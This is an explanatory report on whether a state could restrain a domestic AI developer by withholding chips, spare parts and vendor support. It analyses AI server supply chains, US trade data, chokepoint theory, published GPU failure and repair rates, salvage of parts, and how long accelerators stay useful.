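# Withholding chips: how far a state can control a domestic AI developer through its hardware supply

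## What does it mean to control an AI developer through its chip supply?

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models and sells access to them, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. This requires very large numbers of specialised chips, which break, age and fall behind newer designs. Most of them come from abroad. A government that wants to restrain a developer on its own territory (the host state) can legislate, levy fines or go to court. It can also block the firm from receiving new chips, spare parts and visits from the chipmaker's technicians, then wait for its existing hardware to fail or become outdated. Whether this would restrain the developer depends on how the hardware works, where it comes from and who owns it.

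### The hardware and its uses

An accelerator, or AI chip, is built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. A node is one server holding several accelerators, often eight, along with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and power supplies. A cluster is many nodes networked closely enough to work on one job.

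Developers use clusters in roughly three ways. In training, thousands of accelerators each process a share of the data and constantly exchange results, so a single failed node can halt the whole cluster. Experiments are smaller runs that test a change to the model or the training method before researchers commit a large run to it. Serving, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model to answer customers, and it brings in the revenue.

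Much of the same hardware can serve customers or support research, so a developer short of chips can ration its customers to keep its researchers supplied, or do the reverse. A state that withholds chips reduces the developer's total supply, but the developer decides which work to cut.

### From a design office to a data centre

Nvidia designs the GPUs for its current racks in the United States and sends the design files to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, mainly in Taiwan, though it has begun to make some of these chips in Arizona. Each GPU also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. The South Korean company SK Hynix, a leading supplier, sends its stacks to Taiwan, where TSMC mounts the processor and memory side by side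 on a common base, a step known as advanced packaging. The processor and memory cannot do the job until they are packaged together.

A customs document records the rest of the journey. In March 2026 an agent for Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, asked the US authorities how they would treat a GB300 NVL72, a complete Nvidia rack. The reply, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), describes a rack of 18 trays, each with four GPUs and two ordinary processors, for 72 GPUs in all. The trays arrive from Taiwan already built. Workers in Mexico slot them into the rack, install and fill the cooling system, add the power module and network switch, run the cables, test the machine and pack it for the United States.

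The hardware in this example has crossed three borders: the memory from South Korea into Taiwan, the trays from Taiwan into Mexico, and the finished rack from Mexico into the United States. (Other components come from China and Vietnam, and many servers are shipped directly from Taiwan to the United States.) A US government acting only at its own border controls just the last crossing.

Customs ruled that for the purpose of trade penalties the rack is a product of Taiwan, because the trays do the essential work and the Mexican assembly does not turn them into something new. The ruling matters for reading the trade data, because Mexico sells the United States many servers but most of what it ships starts in Taiwan. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* reports an analysis by the bank Banamex, which found that in the first half of 2026 Mexico sold the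 United States more than $60.4 billion of servers for AI data centres, against $72.2 billion from Taiwan. Over the same months Mexico bought $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan, nearly twice as much as in the whole of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). Taiwanese firms also run many of the Mexican plants. Wiwynn builds servers for US data centres in Ciudad Juárez, according to the Dallas Fed, and Foxconn assembles racks in Mexico for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, according to an Nvidia executive cited by TrendForce.

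### What the import figures count

The United States imported US$143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. An exemption for data-centre hardware spared these goods almost all of a new 25% chip tariff, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES that also gives the import figure.

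"Processing units" matches the legal wording of tariff subheading 8471.50, which covers the part of a computer system that does the computing. In practice that is often a whole server, so the term almost certainly does not mean loose chips here. The size fits too, since Base's *HTS 8471.50.01*, a page on a trade-data site, puts imports under that code at $20.3 billion for January 2026 alone. This reading is an inference and could be wrong.

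If it is right, the category is both too wide and too narrow for measuring AI hardware. It includes the GB300 rack, but also an ordinary Dell database server, which customs officials classified in *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026), and the gaming PCs from Canada in *The tariff classification, country of origin, and eligibility* (2026). Much AI hardware also enters under other codes. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a note by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) place the boards that carry Nvidia's server GPUs under 8471.80 and graphics cards under 8473.30. They also found that US imports under the code for standalone GPUs were far smaller than TSMC's output for Nvidia would suggest. They offer, as no more than a plausible explanation, that most GPUs cross the border inside other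 products. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade with the other across the three codes combined, but the US put most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwan reported more under each of the other two.

The official monthly statistics avoid some of this trouble by sorting imports into about 140 broad groups according to use. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) gives these values for the first half of each year, from which the last column follows:

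| US imports, January–June | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 90.8 | 186.2 | +105% |
| Computer accessories | 69.4 | 106.5 | +54% |
| Semiconductors | 38.0 | 62.0 | +63% |
| All goods | 1,795.3 | 1,780.2 | −1% |

Computer imports doubled in a year when total imports fell slightly. They were still rising in July 2026, when they were $6.9 billion higher than in June, according to *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026).

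These sums of money do not translate directly into working accelerators, though. The monthly values are not adjusted for price changes, so a rise in chip prices can look like a rise in the number of chips. They also include goods that go into a warehouse, and some of the hardware leaves the country again. US exports of computers came to $32.9 billion in the same half-year, including foreign machines sent onward. Importers also enter wrong codes, which hardly affects the totals but can distort the figures for a single product.

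A broader measure gives a similar picture of where the goods come from. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) used a language model to sort thousands of tariff codes by their relevance to building and running AI infrastructure, and put the relevant goods at 23% of all US imports in 2025. That figure includes copper, cooling equipment and power gear as well as servers, so it does not measure chip imports. Mexico and Taiwan each supplied about a quarter of these goods and mainland China less than a tenth, according to a summary of the study in *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026). The two countries' lead is surely greater for servers alone, but it is unclear by how much. Banamex's dollar sums would make up 93% of Hsiao's total if both counted the same goods, but the shares that Mexico News Daily prints beside those sums, 36% for Taiwan and 34.5% for Mexico, imply a considerably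 larger market.

None of these sources gives the most useful figure, the share of accelerators in American data centres that came from abroad. The argument that the dependence is severe is based less on the trade totals than on the fact that nearly every leading accelerator passes through TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

### Is chip supply a chokepoint?

In ordinary use, a chokepoint is a place in a supply chain through which so much must pass that whoever controls it can deny the goods to others. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, gave the word a stricter meaning. They argue that global networks of money, information and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting where others already have. Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian-based cooperative that banks use to send one another payment instructions. It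 linked roughly 500 firms in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions by 2016. By then, a bank shut out of SWIFT had no comparable alternative.

States can use such hubs for coercion, though they did not build them for that purpose. The "chokepoint effect" is a state's capacity to "limit or penalize use of hubs by third parties", which may be other states or private firms. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the wider condition, in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

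Farrell and Newman argue that the state must have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, as well as laws and agencies able to use that jurisdiction. If several states share control of the hubs, they may have to act together. Farrell and Newman distinguish this kind of power from the power that comes from a large home market, and from the simpler case in which one country depends on another for a good it cannot replace. Commodities with many suppliers mostly fall outside the theory.

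The steps in an accelerator's route differ in how well they fit this description. Fabrication at TSMC looks like a hub because customers cluster there, skill accumulates there, and bypassing it is extremely hard. Server assembly looks much less like one. Taiwanese firms hold over 90% of the world server market, according to DIGITIMES, but several of them compete, and they have shown in Mexico that they can move production across an ocean within a few years. Farrell and Newman studied payment messages and the internet in detail, but not chips. They mention supply chains as an area where anecdotes point the same way. Applying their theory to accelerators is a reasonable extension of their work.

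The theory fits a domestic target even less well. The definition allows for private firms as targets, so it does not rule out a state's own companies, but the state may not control a hub. The United States has jurisdiction over Nvidia, an American company whose designs most of the industry uses, and could in principle tell it not to supply a particular customer. France, which hosts the developer Mistral, has no such hold on Nvidia or TSMC. It can control what crosses its border, which matters to Mistral because the company's machines are in France, but the border is not a hub in any global network. Most host states' power over a developer's imports is ordinary territorial authority of this kind, and the border is a chokepoint only in the looser, everyday sense.

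The condition about laws and agencies applies directly to a domestic developer. Farrell and Newman point out that a well-placed state may still lack the legal means to use its position, or may meet strong resistance at home. A government that acts against one of its own prominent companies should expect both problems, since the company can sue and has employees, investors and customers who vote.

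### Who denies the chips to whom

Most writing on chips as a means of pressure concerns a state that denies them to a foreign rival, as the United States has done to China since 2022. The denying state controls part of the supply chain but not the territory where the chips end up. The rival's government supports the developers being denied chips, and can pay for substitutes, tolerate smuggling and retaliate.

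A state can withhold chips more effectively from its own firm than from a foreign one, because it controls the ports, can inspect the data centres and can question the staff. Smuggling is unlikely to work when a rack is the size of a wardrobe and the authorities can visit the building at will. But weakening the firm also harms the state, which would otherwise benefit from its taxes, services and technical lead.

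A foreign state might also deny chips to that firm. Taiwan could stop exports to one American developer, for instance, or Washington could bar Nvidia from supplying Mistral. The outcome then depends on the host state, which may protect the firm and press the supplier to give way, or may quietly welcome the cut-off, leaving the developer under pressure from both states.

Evidence from one of these situations applies only partly to the others, because the ways around a shortage and the burden of maintaining it differ depending on who causes it. The damage to a cluster is much the same in each case.

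### Stopping deliveries does not switch anything off

A developer's compute stock is the total working capacity it can use at a given moment. Resupply is a flow into that stock: new accelerators, but also spare parts, repairs, software updates and visits from the vendor's engineers. From one month to the next,

stock next month = stock now + new accelerators + repairs and replacements − permanent failures.

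When a state stops deliveries, the developer immediately stops receiving new accelerators, but it keeps the ones it has and can still use them. A permanent failure is a fault that ends only when someone repairs or replaces a part. These repairs and replacements decline gradually as the developer uses up its spare pool, the working hardware it keeps in reserve.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators and planned to add 10,000 a month (the numbers are invented). Six months after a cut-off, ignoring failures, it still has 100,000 and can train the same models and serve the same customers as on the day deliveries stopped. But it has 37.5% fewer than the 160,000 it had planned on, and a competitor that also started with 100,000 and kept adding 10,000 a month now has 60% more accelerators than it does. Hardware failures would also reduce the 100,000, at a rate that needs careful estimation.

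Blocking imports also doesn't affect hardware already in the country. Distributors with racks in their warehouses, and companies that want to sell racks from their data centres, can still supply the developer unless the state forbids those sales too.

### Owners and tenants

Not every developer owns the chips it uses. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs it designs, in its own data centres. To stop resupply to Google, the state would have to block Google's own shipments, which it could find fairly easily because TSMC also makes TPUs. OpenAI rents much of its capacity from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The servers it uses may enter the country in the name of a cloud company or a manufacturer, in which case an import ban that names only OpenAI would not cover them.

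A developer that rents its chips from a cloud company may keep growing for a while after new hardware stops coming in, if the company chooses to move capacity to it from other customers. But the developer also depends on the company to keep providing the service. If the state orders the company to end the contract, the developer can lose in an afternoon the computing capacity that an owner would lose over years as its chips broke down. Such an order would be a far stronger measure than stopping resupply, and it would require legal power over cloud contracts, which control of the border does not provide.

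The more modest claim to test is that a host state could weaken a developer over a period of months by stopping its resupply while leaving the installed machines alone. A weakened developer may have less computing capacity than it had when the cut-off began, or less than its rivals have. The first depends on how fast hardware fails and how much of the repair work needs imported parts, and the second on how fast rivals add better chips. The invented example suggests that the developer would fall behind its rivals well before its machines wore out, but working out how long either would take would require data on actual failure rates and purchases.

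## How much AI hardware fails, and what do repairs depend on?

Developers rarely publish how many accelerators they scrap. Their engineering papers instead report how often an event stopped a training job, which is easier to log. The hardware behind such an event, called an interruption, often works again after a reset, so only some interruptions are permanent failures. Estimating how many requires several studies, because each research team counted something different.

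### What stopped the Llama 3 run

The most detailed public count of AI hardware failures comes from Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of the training run for the largest Llama 3 model. The run used 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

Meta's engineers recorded 466 interruptions in the 54 days, 47 of them planned for work such as firmware upgrades. Of the 419 unexpected ones, they attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Another 42 came from other parts of the GPU, 54 from software bugs, 35 from network switches and cables, and 32 from unplanned maintenance on individual servers. The remaining 36 had ten less common causes, including network cards (seven interruptions) and power supplies (three).

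The paper gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The printed percentages add up to about 95%, and correcting this one brings them to 100%, so the error is almost certainly in the percentage rather than the count. The calculations below use the counts.

To turn them into yearly rates, multiply the GPUs by the days and divide by 365:

16,384 GPUs × 54 days = 884,736 GPU-days, or about 2,424 GPU-years.

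- All unexpected interruptions: 419 ÷ 2,424 = 17% per GPU per year
- Faulty GPUs and their memory: 220 ÷ 2,424 = 9%
- Faulty GPUs alone: 148 ÷ 2,424 = 6%

Epoch AI did the first calculation in GPU-hours and got one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about six years of running. This figure measures how often the job stopped for any reason, averaged per GPU. Epoch AI presents it as how often a single H100 fails, but the 419 interruptions include those caused by software bugs and network cables.

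When one GPU stops, the others wait while the job restarts from its last saved state. Even so, more than 90% of the time in Meta's run went to useful training, and engineers had to make substantial manual interventions only three times.

Larger training jobs lose a greater share of their time to failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at about 100,000 GPUs, Meta's engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to ten minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. They raised this to 80% with software that restarts only the group of GPUs containing the fault while the other groups keep training. A developer cut off from new hardware could do the same, because the software fix requires no new parts.

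### Why an interruption is often not a broken chip

Engineers usually learn whether a GPU has failed for good only after the job running on it has stopped. On Delta, a computing system at the University of Illinois, staff let any other jobs on the node finish, then reboot the node and run a health check. A node that passes returns to service, while one that fails stays out of use until someone physically replaces the GPU. The first version of a 2025 study of Delta, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* by Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, describes this procedure.

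The later version, *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), describes an H100 that hit a memory error it could not correct in November 2024, which crashed the job running on it. The node began taking jobs again about 19 hours later, after a reset in which the GPU replaced the faulty row of memory with one of its built-in spare rows. Recovery mechanisms of this kind dealt with 92% of the uncorrectable memory errors on Delta's H100s. Spare rows are limited, though, and staff replace GPUs that keep running out of them.

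Many of the 72 memory faults in the Llama 3 run may have ended the same way, so 9% a year is an upper bound on permanent failures of GPUs and memory. The 6% for faulty GPUs alone is also an upper bound on permanent failures, because a GPU that stops a job may recover after a reset. The 17% is the loosest bound because it also includes causes unrelated to the GPU.

One bad machine can also add many events to the count. In a later Meta training job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to seven servers. On Delta, the researchers logged 38,905 memory errors of one type. All of them came from four GPUs, and one of those GPUs produced 99% of them.

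These bounds cover only faults that stopped the job, so they omit any GPU that engineers found dead during testing or planned maintenance. Fifty-four days is also too short to show much about how GPUs fail as they age. Epoch AI notes that new hardware tends to fail more often at first, as manufacturing and installation faults come to light, and then less often. It considers Meta's cluster to be past that early period. A firm that cannot buy replacements will have to run its GPUs for much longer, and none of these studies follows the same machines for more than about two and a half years.

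### What other operators counted

Meta has also studied 11 months of records from two of its research clusters, which had 24,000 A100 GPUs (the model before the H100) between them. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) bases its main failure rate on jobs using more than 128 GPUs. It counts jobs that ended because a node died and jobs that failed at about the time of a serious hardware alarm. The larger cluster had 6.50 such failures per 1,000 nodes a day, and the smaller one had 2.34.

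IBM's figure is narrower because it counts only servers that crashed, not those that slowed down or produced wrong results without crashing. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), a paper on the company's AI training system, Vela, reports that about 2% of servers crashed each month on average over two years, and 5% at worst. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Huawei, cites this as 2–5% of servers suffering hardware failures each month, which makes the worst case look like part of the normal range.

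The Delta researchers counted errors in the system's logs, treating repeats of the same message within five seconds as one. For each gigabyte of memory, the average time between errors was about 8.5 million hours on the H100s and 11.3 million on the A100s. Delta's H100s have 96 gigabytes each and its A100s have 40, so an H100 averages one memory error about every ten years and an A100 one every 32 years. The newer H100 has more frequent memory errors mostly because it has more memory. It did far better on other parts, and the researchers saw no errors on the links between H100s, for example. But they had only 146 days of H100 data, and the memory figure implies roughly two dozen errors in that time.

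The table puts these counts on a common scale. Where a source gives a rate per server, the last column shows that rate divided by eight, assuming eight GPUs per server.

| Source | Hardware | What the researchers counted | Reported rate | Events per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s | Unexpected interruptions of one job | 419 in 54 days | 17% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions of a recurring job | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 10% |
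| Kokolis and colleagues, larger cluster | 16,000 A100s | Large jobs ended by a node or hardware fault | 6.50 per 1,000 nodes a day | 30% |
| Kokolis and colleagues, smaller cluster | 8,000 A100s | The same | 2.34 per 1,000 nodes a day | 11% |
| *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* | Thousands of GPUs | Server crashes | 2% of servers a month | 3% |
| Cui and colleagues | 608 H100s | Uncorrectable memory errors | One per 8.5 million gigabyte-hours | 10% |
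| Cui and colleagues | 448 A100s | Uncorrectable memory errors | One per 11.3 million gigabyte-hours | 3% |

The last column runs from 3% to 30%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what each team counted. On Meta's larger research cluster alone, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 nodes a day over the year. A driver bug caused most of the failures in late 2023, and a handful of nodes with bad network links raised the rate in the summer of 2024. The rate also appeared to rise when Meta added a new health check, which detected faults that had probably been there already.

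None of these figures is a count of replaced GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues come closest, noting that staff swapped GPUs on the larger cluster at about three times the rate of the smaller one. The clusters' failure rates differ by a similar factor, 2.8, so interruptions may be a fair guide to which cluster will need more new GPUs. But the paper does not give the number of GPUs replaced per year.

Meta's newer training job allows a tighter estimate. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions by cause, and attribute 50 to faulty GPU computation and 155 to GPU memory. If those shares apply to the overall rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day, GPU and memory faults together come to about 3% per GPU per year, against 9% in the Llama 3 run. The rate for faulty computation alone falls from 6% to under 1%. Some of that drop may come from how faults were labelled, since another 122 interruptions are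 listed as faults in the connection between devices, and some of those involved GPUs. The engineers also credit their "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs" for the lower rate, but a GPU they remove before it stops a job is still out of use. The low rate may not hold in bigger jobs. One failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 GPUs is about 6.4 per 1,000 servers a day, nearly three times what the team measured on 32,000.

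The evidence is consistent with a few per cent of GPUs failing permanently each year, with 9% as a cautious upper figure. How much total capacity a developer loses over a year or two depends on repairs and on how the failures are distributed across its nodes.

### Newer racks and other chips

Much less has been published about failures in Nvidia's current racks, which are built around its Blackwell generation of GPUs. Kokolis and colleagues expected that with the GB200, technicians would have to repair whole racks rather than single servers. A fault that disables an older server takes eight GPUs offline. In a rack like the GB300 in the customs ruling, technicians can remove one bad tray with its four GPUs, but a fault in the shared cooling system or in the links between trays can idle all 72.

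*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, discusses unreliability and downtime from the GB200's backplane, the part that connects the trays. The analysis dates from August 2025, early in the product's life, and early faults tend to decline as makers correct them. Neither the H100 failure rates nor the complaints about the first GB200 racks can safely be applied to a Blackwell cluster running today.

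Comparable public figures for Google's TPUs are hard to find. Google is in effect its own vendor, with its own engineers, diagnostic tools and software, so an order forbidding a vendor to deal with it would do little to prevent repairs. Google would still need TSMC to make replacement chips.

### Spares are normal practice

Operators keep spare nodes so that a stopped job can restart without waiting for a repair. The team that trained K2, an openly published language model, used 60 nodes and kept four more as backups, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). The team had hardware problems almost every week. IBM keeps about 10% of its nodes as spares.

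The Delta researchers used a simulation to estimate how much reserve capacity a large job needs. In the first version of their study, they estimated 5% if the job recovered from a failure within five minutes and 20% if recovery took 40 minutes. The final version gives 5% for a job that must be available 99.9% of the time. That reserve mainly covers nodes that are temporarily out of service.

Operators size their pools of spare nodes assuming they will be refilled. IBM, for example, refills its buffer with new and repaired nodes. Epoch AI estimates that a cluster of a million GPUs, in 125,000 nodes, would lose 20 nodes an hour and need only 480 spares if each replacement took a day. If replacements stopped arriving and every failed node stayed broken, those spares would run out in 24 hours. In practice, most failed nodes would come back after a reset, so the pool would last a good deal longer.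 But an ordinary pool is designed only to cover the wait for a repair, so a developer that wanted to outlast a long cut-off would have to stockpile extra nodes.

### What a repair needs

A host state could interfere with repairs by forbidding the vendor to deal with the firm or by stopping parts at the border. These measures overlap only partly. Under a ban on dealings, the firm could still buy memory modules from another supplier, and border checks wouldn't prevent it from getting advice by phone from an engineer abroad. If the vendor repairs boards abroad, border checks could also stop the firm's own boards from coming back.

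Large developers can usually find the faulty machine themselves. Salpekar and colleagues tested their own tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Harder cases take longer, and each of the seven servers that were corrupting numbers took between several hours and several days to find.

Working out what is wrong inside the GPU is a further step, and the vendor knows things about it that the customer does not. The error code that Delta's staff saw most often in their early H100 data had no detailed description in Nvidia's manual, and its cause remained unknown. Even Meta, with its large engineering staff, had help from Nvidia teams in Israel, whom Kokolis and colleagues thank for helping to track down failures and problems with network speed. If the state bars the vendor from dealing with the firm, that help stops. The firm could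 still isolate bad machines but would understand fewer of the faults.

GPUs and the boards that hold them are the parts a developer is least able to replace without the vendor. In IBM's servers, the GPUs sit on a large board supplied as a unit, and failure of this board was a main cause of crashes. Faults in the links and switches that join the GPUs were a less common cause. In both cases, IBM has to take the machine out of the cluster until someone, usually the vendor, fixes or replaces the faulty part. When the vendor withdraws, a developer loses warranty replacements and has to look for working boards in its own stock or on the second-hand market.

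Many faults lie outside the GPU. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 servers that kept failing and classified their faults. GPUs accounted for 28% of the faults, memory modules for 21%, and the internal connections between devices for 15%. Network cards made up 8%, power supplies 5%, and optical parts, which send data between machines as light, just under 3%. IBM's own staff replace faulty memory modules and get the server back in service relatively quickly.

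A firm can do the same with drives, power supplies, fans and pumps if it has the parts, and it has a choice of suppliers for most of these. The supply of network gear is less certain because Nvidia also makes many of the network cards and switches in AI clusters. A firm can work around some bad links without new hardware by having the switches reroute data. In one test with faulty links, Kokolis and colleagues found that rerouting made the network much faster.

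Cheap parts can still put expensive ones out of use. One IBM training job on 768 GPUs suddenly ran almost three times slower because of a power fault in a single node. The node had cut its GPUs from 400 watts to about 150 to protect them, and every other GPU had to wait for it. If customs officers held up power parts, the developer might lose the use of working accelerators. Cooling matters more in the newest racks, where liquid has to reach every tray, but a local contractor may be able to repair the plumbing.

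**Firmware and drivers.** Firmware is the software inside a device, and a driver lets the operating system control it. Both need frequent updates on training hardware, including bug fixes and urgent security patches, according to *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping jobs running through interruptions. Meta had 47 planned stops in 54 days, many of them for such work.

The installed versions would keep working after a cut-off, but their bugs would remain. On Meta's research clusters, one type of GPU failure came from a change in the code and went away only with a driver patch. In the later training job, a firmware bug made some storage drives stop accepting new data. The firm could write workarounds or switch off a faulty feature, as Amazon's cloud division advises customers to do with one GPU component. It could hardly rewrite the vendor's software, much of which is proprietary. But a driver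 is a file, so a third party can pass on a copy, which a state could find harder to stop than a shipment of boards.

The effect of losing software licences depends on the contract and on how the software enforces it. A program that checks its subscription with the vendor could stop working when the subscription lapses, while other programs would keep running without updates, perhaps unlawfully. A developer that relies mainly on open software and its own tools would be less affected.

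Without supplier support, the firm can still do most of the daily maintenance: finding bad nodes, resetting them, changing ordinary parts and routing around bad links. It loses access to new GPUs and boards, official fixes and expert help with faults it cannot explain. The effect might be barely noticeable at first, but a new bug or a run of failed boards could then cause a sudden drop in working capacity.

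### Repair without the vendor

Press reports since 2025 describe independent workshops in China that repair Nvidia AI chips barred from the country by US export rules. Owners have good reason not to send these chips back to Nvidia, so they pay local workshops to fix them. This trade suggests that independent workshops can repair at least some faults, since it could hardly last if the repairs never worked.

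It is weaker evidence on how many failures technicians can repair. A workshop can replace a fan or a circuit-board component, or use parts from a dead board to revive another, but it cannot make a new GPU. The workshops also have a reason to exaggerate their success. And a repaired chip that runs one customer's jobs may not last months in a cluster where a single fault stops thousands of other chips.

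The legal position also differs, because China's government was not trying to deprive these owners of working chips. A host state trying to restrain its own developer could order domestic workshops to refuse the developer's boards, and could inspect the workshops. The developer might then hire the technicians itself, which would make repair an internal matter that a ban on outside dealings would not cover.

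### Salvage

A developer can also repair some machines with parts from others, which helps because a broken GPU often puts working ones out of use too. At a fault rate of 6% per GPU per year, two eight-GPU nodes would have roughly one fault a year between them.

Suppose that 100 eight-GPU nodes each lose one GPU, and that the developer's jobs need complete nodes. Without repair, all 100 nodes stand idle, although 700 of their 800 GPUs still work. Technicians can strip 13 of the nodes, which hold 91 working GPUs, and use 87 of those GPUs to complete the other 87 nodes. This reduces the loss from 100 nodes to 13 without any new GPUs.

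The 13 stripped nodes also yield processors, memory modules, network cards and power supplies for later repairs. But the method depends on having working boards to hold the GPUs. The developer can rebuild only as many nodes as it has working boards or sets of eight working GPUs, whichever is fewer. Suppose that 60 of the 100 nodes have each lost one GPU, and the other 40 have a broken board but eight good GPUs. The developer then has 740 working GPUs, enough for 92 nodes, but only 60 working boards. It can rebuild 60 nodes, and 260 good GPUs go unused. IBM's experience with board failures suggests that a shortage of boards could limit repairs in practice.

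The work also takes skill. A technician has to remove a heavy cooler, move a delicate module without damaging its contacts, and test the rebuilt node under load. The GPUs must also be compatible models. If technicians break one in every 20 GPUs they move, moving the 87 GPUs in the first example would break about four more, which would use up the four left over.

In Blackwell racks, the easiest unit to move is a whole tray of four GPUs. If 18 racks each have one dead GPU, technicians who exchange only whole trays can use the 17 good trays from one rack to replace the bad trays in the other 17. The developer then has 17 complete racks, but it has lost the use of 72 GPUs when only 18 are dead, because each bad tray also holds three good ones. To recover those, it would have to repair the trays.

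Some work can be done on incomplete machines. A node with seven working GPUs can still run many small experiments. Li and colleagues found that a system serving customers can also recover without replacing failed hardware. They ran DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model that divides part of its work among many small networks called experts, on 80 Huawei accelerators and designed the system to continue after one failed permanently. Service resumed in about ten seconds, compared with 83 for a full restart. In large installations, the model could lose one expert in 32 with little effect on its accuracy. A developer short of parts could therefore use its complete nodes for training and its damaged ones for experiments and customers' requests.

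## How quickly do working chips fall behind?

Even a developer that repaired every fault would fall behind after a cut-off, because its competitors would keep buying better chips. Any estimate of how fast depends on which of three chip lifespans it uses, and writers on AI hardware often confuse them. A chip's physical lifetime ends when it breaks for good. Its economic lifetime ends when its output is no longer worth the electricity and floor space it uses. Its frontier lifetime ends when developers stop training leading models on that type of chip.

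Companies also report a depreciation period in their accounts, the number of years over which they spread the cost of a purchase. Managers estimate this period, and in 2025 investors and academics began to argue publicly that many of the estimates were too long.

### How long chips keep working

Some commentators say that a data-centre GPU physically lasts one to three years. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* attributes the figure to an anonymous AI architect at Google, whom an account called Tech Fund quoted on X. But the article also reports that Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, said the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are still running at 100% utilisation. Vahdat is the better source, but he was describing the chips that survived, and his remark doesn't show how many others Google had to discard.

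Counts of whole fleets avoid that problem. The blogger Goedecke cites supercomputer records showing that over 95% of GPUs survived three years. After six years, more than 90% of the GPUs near the bottom of each cage still worked, compared with just over 60% of those at the top. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that staff physically replaced six of the 1,056 GPUs in the University of Illinois's Delta system during the periods that researchers studied. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s, although the H100 rate is based on only two replacements in 146 days.

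Used chips can last too. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s (the model before the A100) for a year and replaced one GPU, five ordinary processors and two network cards. They had tested the GPUs beforehand and rejected the weak ones, so a buyer of unsorted cards could not expect as good a result. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), staff at Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, use their GPUs intensively for five or six years and then for lighter work for several more.

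Most data-centre GPUs therefore probably last well beyond three years, and many beyond six. This is least certain for the newest GPUs, because they draw more power than the chips in the long-running fleets, and Goedecke acknowledges that they may be less reliable.

### When a working chip is no longer worth running

According to Zeoli, an A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour six years after its launch and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. Five cents of that is for power, and nearly all the rest is for data centre space. The estimate leaves out staff and repairs, but it suggests that an owner who has already paid for the chip still earns money by leaving it on.

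An owner may remove an old chip that still makes a profit if the building has no spare electricity and a newer chip would earn more from the same supply. The old chip's economic lifetime then depends on whether the owner can buy a replacement. A developer that can't buy new chips has nothing better to put in the space, so a cut-off lengthens the economic lifetime of every chip the developer already has.

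How far a chip has fallen behind also depends on the job, so an old chip can be a sensible choice for some work and hopeless for other work. Cao and colleagues compared the cost of electricity per token, the word fragments that language models process and produce. With a small model of 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each token cost a little over twice as much on their V100s as on an H100. With a model of 70 billion parameters, it cost roughly 30 times as much. A V100 has only 16 gigabytes of memory, so the larger model has to be spread across many cards.

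### How long chips train leading models

Epoch AI has measured the "frontier lifespan" of commercial AI chips, which it defines as the time from a chip's public release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute at publication.

The analysts left out any chip that had trained a frontier model within the previous seven months, because developers might use it again. They chose seven months because 95% of the gaps between frontier models trained on the same modern chip were shorter than that. They also repeated the analysis for a much wider set of notable models:

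| Chips | Models | Chip designs | Median lifespan | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the V100 | Frontier | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6–3.7 years |
| V100 and newer | Frontier | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3–4.5 years |
| V100 and newer | All notable | 9 | 2.1 years | 0.3–6.5 years |

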